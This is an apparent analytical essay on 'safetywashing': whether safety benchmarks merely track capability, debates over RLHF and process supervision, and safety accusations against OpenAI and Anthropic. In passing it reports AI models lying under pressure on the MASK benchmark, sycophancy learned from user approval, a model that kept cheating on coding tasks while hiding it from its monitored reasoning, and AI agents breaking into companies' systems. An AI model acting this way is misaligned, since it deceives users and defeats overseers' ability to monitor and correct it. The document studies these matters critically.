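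The argument is reasonable as advice about where to look first, but each step can fail. Correlations change, so early ones can mislead researchers. The authors noted that TruthfulQA had seemed less tied to scale among weaker models, and they guessed that sycophancy, which was getting worse with capability, might change in the same way. They also acknowledged that a highly correlated benchmark might miss ways in which a safety property differs from capability. Finally, a problem can improve and still not become small enough. If a new chatbot gives dangerous advice half as often but answers ten times as many questions, people receive five times as much dangerous advice.

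The most serious difficulty is that a high correlation does not show why safety scores are improving or whether they will continue to improve, and a funder needs to know both to decide whether to leave a problem alone. If scores rise because each new model gets better safety training, they may stop rising once the people who develop that training move to other problems. Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated this, because they wanted researchers to find techniques that make safety improve with scale. Once developers have widely adopted such a technique, researchers can move on. But that means a high correlation can be the result of successful safety research.

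Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research group Timaeus, drew a different lesson from Sutton in *The Sweet Lesson* (2025). He argued that solutions to safety problems should get better with more compute. One example is debate, in which two AI assistants argue over an answer. If the procedure is well designed, a longer and deeper debate should make the judge more confident that the assistants are being honest. Another example is a contest between a team trying to get a model to cause harm undetected and a team trying to stop it, where more rounds should give a better estimate of the risk. Hoogland said that the 2024 paper was about which problems to choose, while his post was about what the solutions should look like.

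The two positions are compatible, but Hoogland's makes the correlation harder to interpret because a solution of this kind would tie safety to compute by design. Hoogland's position also requires the procedure to approach something safe as compute grows. A commenter gave the example of training on human feedback, where a model is trained to score well with a second model that stands in for human judges. With enough training, the measured reward keeps rising while the quality people care about starts to fall. The commenter noted that a larger stand-in reduces the problem.

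### Can anyone build the recommended kind of benchmark?

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the 2024 paper, attempts to provide the separate test of honesty that the earlier paper recommended. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, made with the intention that someone else accept it. Under this definition, a model can be honest but inaccurate if it believes something false.

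MASK has 1,500 examples, each based on a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, such as drafting a press statement. Separately, they ask about the fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another language model then identifies the claim in the first model's response under pressure, and software compares that claim with the belief. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automated verdicts matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

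Across 27 models, accuracy correlated with training compute at 87.3%, while the honesty score correlated at −59.9%. The design therefore separated accuracy from honesty, which TruthfulQA mixes together. Safety methods could also raise the honesty score without a larger model. An instruction to be honest added 12.2 points for Llama 2 7B, and a method that adjusts a model's internal representations added 13.1 points for Llama 2 13B. A developer could reasonably present such gains as differential progress, at least on this measure.

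But a correlation of −59.9% is far from zero, and part of it comes from the scoring. The honesty score is the share of examples on which a model doesn't lie, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief raise its score. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on only 13.1% of examples, about half the rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (26.6%). But it was also openly honest on only 13.9%, compared with 47.6% for Claude. Among the examples on which each model was clearly honest or clearly lying, Llama lied 49% of the time and Claude 36%.

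Ren, Agarwal and colleagues checked for this by leaving out examples on which a model had no belief. The correlation with compute weakened but stayed negative. They also tried a stricter score, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. With the same examples left out, they found no correlation between this score and compute. This version comes closest to following the 2024 paper's recommendation.

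It is less certain that MASK measures only honesty. The researchers designed the situations so that a false answer would be intended to mislead, but they did not test for that intention in each answer. Some prompts ask the model to produce disinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods, so a model that complies may be showing obedience as much as dishonesty. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's classifications 83.6% of the time, which supports their view that the benchmark measures honesty.

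## Which research and company claims have been called safetywashing, and is the charge fair?

Ren and colleagues described three ways capabilities work gets labeled as safety work. In "safety by association", people assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes must be about safety, even when the same paper would pass for ordinary capabilities work if someone else had written it. Companies also mislabel work for public relations, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. And researchers seeking money from safety funders have a reason to describe their projects as safety work. Ren and colleagues didn't measure how common any of this is, but they also made the charge against two specific lines of research, training on human preferences and scalable oversight, where it is easier to check.

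### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers from a model. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. In the usual version, if answers A and B score a and b, the estimated chance that a person would prefer A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. The developers then train the first model to give answers that score highly.

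RLHF does not separate safety from usefulness. Raters teach the model to refuse when they mark down instructions for making poison, and to program better when they prefer working code to broken code. Ren and colleagues argued that people prefer more capable assistants, so "aligning" a model with preferences largely means making it more capable. Scores on the two preference tests they examined, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, do correlate with capability, and some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench without any training as assistants. The chat models did worse than base models on one safety measure, RMS calibration error, which was 11.5% higher on average. RLHF may not be the whole cause, since chat models go through other training too.

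In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended the development of RLHF, which he had worked on at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, at first under Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. He regarded RLHF as a first step and expected the simple version to run into trouble once people could no longer judge the consequences of a model's actions. The remedies that interested him, such as debate between AI systems, also depend on learning from expensive human judgements, which most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought impractical. He argued that building the simple version would show that it could work, expose its real failures, and give safety researchers practice in implementing ideas. The alternative, as he saw it, was an alignment community that avoided any problem whose solution might make AI more useful.

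Christiano also guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He doubted that holding RLHF back would have helped much, because people would have underestimated what AI could do and then caught up abruptly.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after the success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because anyone could talk to it and few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought training ChatGPT to imitate good conversations, without RLHF, would have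 had a very similar effect.

Part of the disagreement was about what total to compare the $10 billion with. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano accepted that. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into pursuing general intelligence. Neither had data that could settle the question, but both accepted that ChatGPT had sped up AI development.

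Habryka later offered a natural experiment in Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft had released in its search engine Bing, which became notorious for threatening and insulting users. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, and Habryka concluded from this that RLHF was what made a chatbot a product companies could sell. If the guess is right, the case supports both sides. It suggests that RLHF mattered commercially, but Sydney was hard to sell because of its behaviour, which RLHF was meant to improve.

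Christiano conceded more on timing. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on much smaller models, and was off by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. I find this objection more damaging than the one about ChatGPT, because it reduces the safety benefit that was supposed to justify the work's downsides.

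Almost all chatbot developers later adopted RLHF, and its main weakness became well known. People like agreement and praise, so a model that learns from their approval can learn to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and partly blamed the extra weight it had given to users' thumbs-up ratings.

Christiano himself had warned against a "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, which is close to what Ren and colleagues mean by safety by association. Their charge is fair against a laboratory that presents a high preference score as evidence of safety. It is much weaker against the original project, because Christiano said what problem he was trying to solve and acknowledged the downside.

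### Scalable oversight and process supervision

The case for scalable oversight is that people will need to supervise systems that outperform them, for instance to check that a superhuman programmer isn't slipping malicious code into its work. Ren and colleagues countered that every developer will eventually need better feedback than ordinary people can give, simply to keep improving its models. On that view, scalable oversight is capabilities research that developers won't need until later. They also complained that the term increasingly meant giving feedback on a model's reasoning and raising its mathematics scores.

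OpenAI's best-known work of this kind is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, including Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's old team. The researchers collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that each step was correct. Multiplying these chances gives a score for the whole solution, so one doubtful step can greatly lower the score of an otherwise convincing answer. Three steps rated 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3 score 0.27, while three steps each rated 0.8 score 0.51.

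"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested process supervision, which trains a reward model on feedback about each step of a solution. For each problem, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked the best. This solved 78% of a sample of competition problems, a capability gain over the 72% solved with a reward model that had learned only from whether final answers were right. The paper also claimed a safety gain, because process supervision rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model rewarded only for its answers may reach them through reasoning nobody would approve of. It added that safety methods often make models perform worse, which discourages developers from using them, but that process supervision improved performance.

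That is a serious defence, since a safety method only helps if people adopt it. But the researchers measured results only in mathematics. They also used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions, not to retrain the model that wrote them, so the experiment could not show whether such training produces more trustworthy reasoning.

Christiano's post offers a useful test for work like this, because he was enthusiastic about training AI to give more correct answers where people can't easily judge the results and no other feedback exists. Competition mathematics fails that test because it has answer keys. A defender could correctly reply that researchers need answer keys to find out whether a method of oversight works at all. But a higher mathematics score doesn't show that the method improves oversight. To show that, researchers would need to report how much better people judge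 a model's work with the method than without it, preferably when the model is trying to mislead them.

Later results have weakened the safety argument. In its 2025 description of its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed step-by-step reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It relied mainly on checking final answers instead. The same year, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. After heavy training of this kind, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. Training a model to produce reasoning that people approve of can therefore make that reasoning less informative.

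The charge of safetywashing fits process supervision better than it fits early RLHF, because Lightman and colleagues measured the capability gain but only argued for the safety gain. They stated both openly, so readers could tell which gain they had measured.

### Would a questionnaire help?

In the comments on Scholl's post, Hendrycks offered X-Risk Sheets, a questionnaire in which researchers would set out such arguments whenever they claim that a paper reduces existential risk. The commenter Bird Concept expected the sheets to lead to box-ticking and more safetywashing, and criticized one from Hendrycks's own group. It accompanied a paper on using AI to forecast events, and its argument was that better forecasts would help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI might cause. Bird Concept had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting AI, and had given it up after concluding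 that it didn't matter much for alignment.

Hendrycks's colleague TW123 defended the sheets because critics can examine a written claim. TW123 wanted to require them only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding, and hoped reviewers would challenge each entry.

The argument over RLHF partly supports TW123. Christiano wrote down an estimate, Habryka criticized it, and within a few exchanges they had settled on a figure both could accept and narrowed their disagreement to a more specific question. But Christiano volunteered his reasoning to readers who knew the subject well, and a compulsory form written for a reviewer with thirty others to read may not produce anything similar.

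### Company claims

Critics accuse companies of safetywashing for making false claims, breaking promises or pursuing strategies the critics consider dangerous. Each accusation requires different evidence, and some of the best-known cases don't fit neatly into any of these categories.

One example is Google DeepMind's use of BBQ, a test of social bias. Suppose a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old apply for a job, and the question is which of them is bad with computers. With no more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. In BBQ Disambiguated, the text adds that the 20-year-old couldn't open a spreadsheet. The test's designers included this version for comparison with the ambiguous one, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported higher scores on it as a safety result.

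Ren and colleagues thought such scores were irrelevant to safety, which goes slightly too far, because a model that ignores the text and picks the 70-year-old has shown a bias. But the score mostly reflects reading comprehension, so even an accurate score can mislead when it is labeled "safety". This is safetywashing in the sense that doesn't require intent, and Ren and colleagues called it a mistake.

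At least eight US states made a more serious charge when they sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They are suing under consumer protection laws, mainly over harm to children and vulnerable adults, but also over AI agents that broke into other companies' systems.

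AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) gives a fuller version of OpenAI's reply, which was that it has built protections for children and that outside experts review its policies and ChatGPT's behaviour. That doesn't answer the allegation, because a company can test a product and still overstate how well it did so. The allegations may also all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states have so far only alleged that OpenAI misled the public, but if they can show what it said and how its testing fell short, they will have proved a false claim about safety, and the safetywashing label will fit.

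### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, so it is more exposed to this charge than its rivals. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while racing to build self-improving AI, which the company has warned could escape human control. They also say it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

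The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster, the environmental campaigner Bill McKibben, and Geoffrey Irving, who started the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models. People who disagree this much about AI can hardly share one idea of what a safe company would do, so the list is better evidence that they distrust Anthropic than that the company has any particular fault.

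The complaint about pledges is the most specific. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did, as the Center for AI Safety points out in an announcement described in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic could argue that pausing alone would only let less careful developers take the lead. But that was equally true when it made the commitments, and people who joined or trusted the company because of them have a reasonable grievance. Dropping the commitments broke a promise, but it amounts to safetywashing only if Anthropic still takes credit for them.

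Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models but had gradually reversed course since 2024. The French company Mistral, which came last in the index, argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises openly available models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. Its low grade partly reflects a disagreement about strategy and doesn't show that Mistral has misled anyone.

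The complaint about lobbying rests partly on a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. He pointed out that Anthropic had long justified building leading models partly by the influence this would give it over policy. If the company uses that influence to ask for weak rules, its justification is much less convincing.

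Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wrote the draft because policymakers had asked to see its published proposals in legislative language, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see passed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that everyone in Washington takes a circulated bill as what its sponsor is asking for. The dispute is a good test of the safetywashing charge because anyone can compare the bill's text with what Anthropic says it wants.

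The accusation of racing is different because Anthropic is open about what it is doing. In June 2026, two of its leaders warned that AI might soon develop itself without human involvement and that the industry needed a "brake pedal" (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*). Anthropic defends carrying on as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. A forum commenter, kouteiheika, quoted that passage with scorn, cited the company's military work, and argued that the real danger is the rich and powerful monopolising the technology.

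The bet fails if Anthropic's presence speeds up the whole race, or if competition erodes the caution that was meant to set the company apart. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, as Fortune (2026) reported. His inside experience gives that judgement some weight, but it doesn't show what would have happened without Anthropic. Someone can also think the bet reckless without thinking that Anthropic has misrepresented it. The charge of safetywashing adds to that criticism only where the company's marketing implies that the danger is under control, contrary to its own warnings.

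The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, is behind both the best-known measurement of safetywashing and the best-known recent accusation. Nine of the 2024 paper's 12 authors were affiliated with the center, and Hendrycks contributed the idea. In the newsletter, he and Hiscott write that the center led the MisAnthropic Statement. The center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), understates this role, saying only that the center "joined" a coalition in signing.

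The paper deserves more trust than this might suggest, since it found that scores on ETHICS and ImageNet-A, two tests Hendrycks helped create, correlate highly with capabilities. That finding doesn't make the statement more credible, however, because other researchers can recalculate the paper's correlations but can't use benchmark scores to establish whether Anthropic's bet is reckless.
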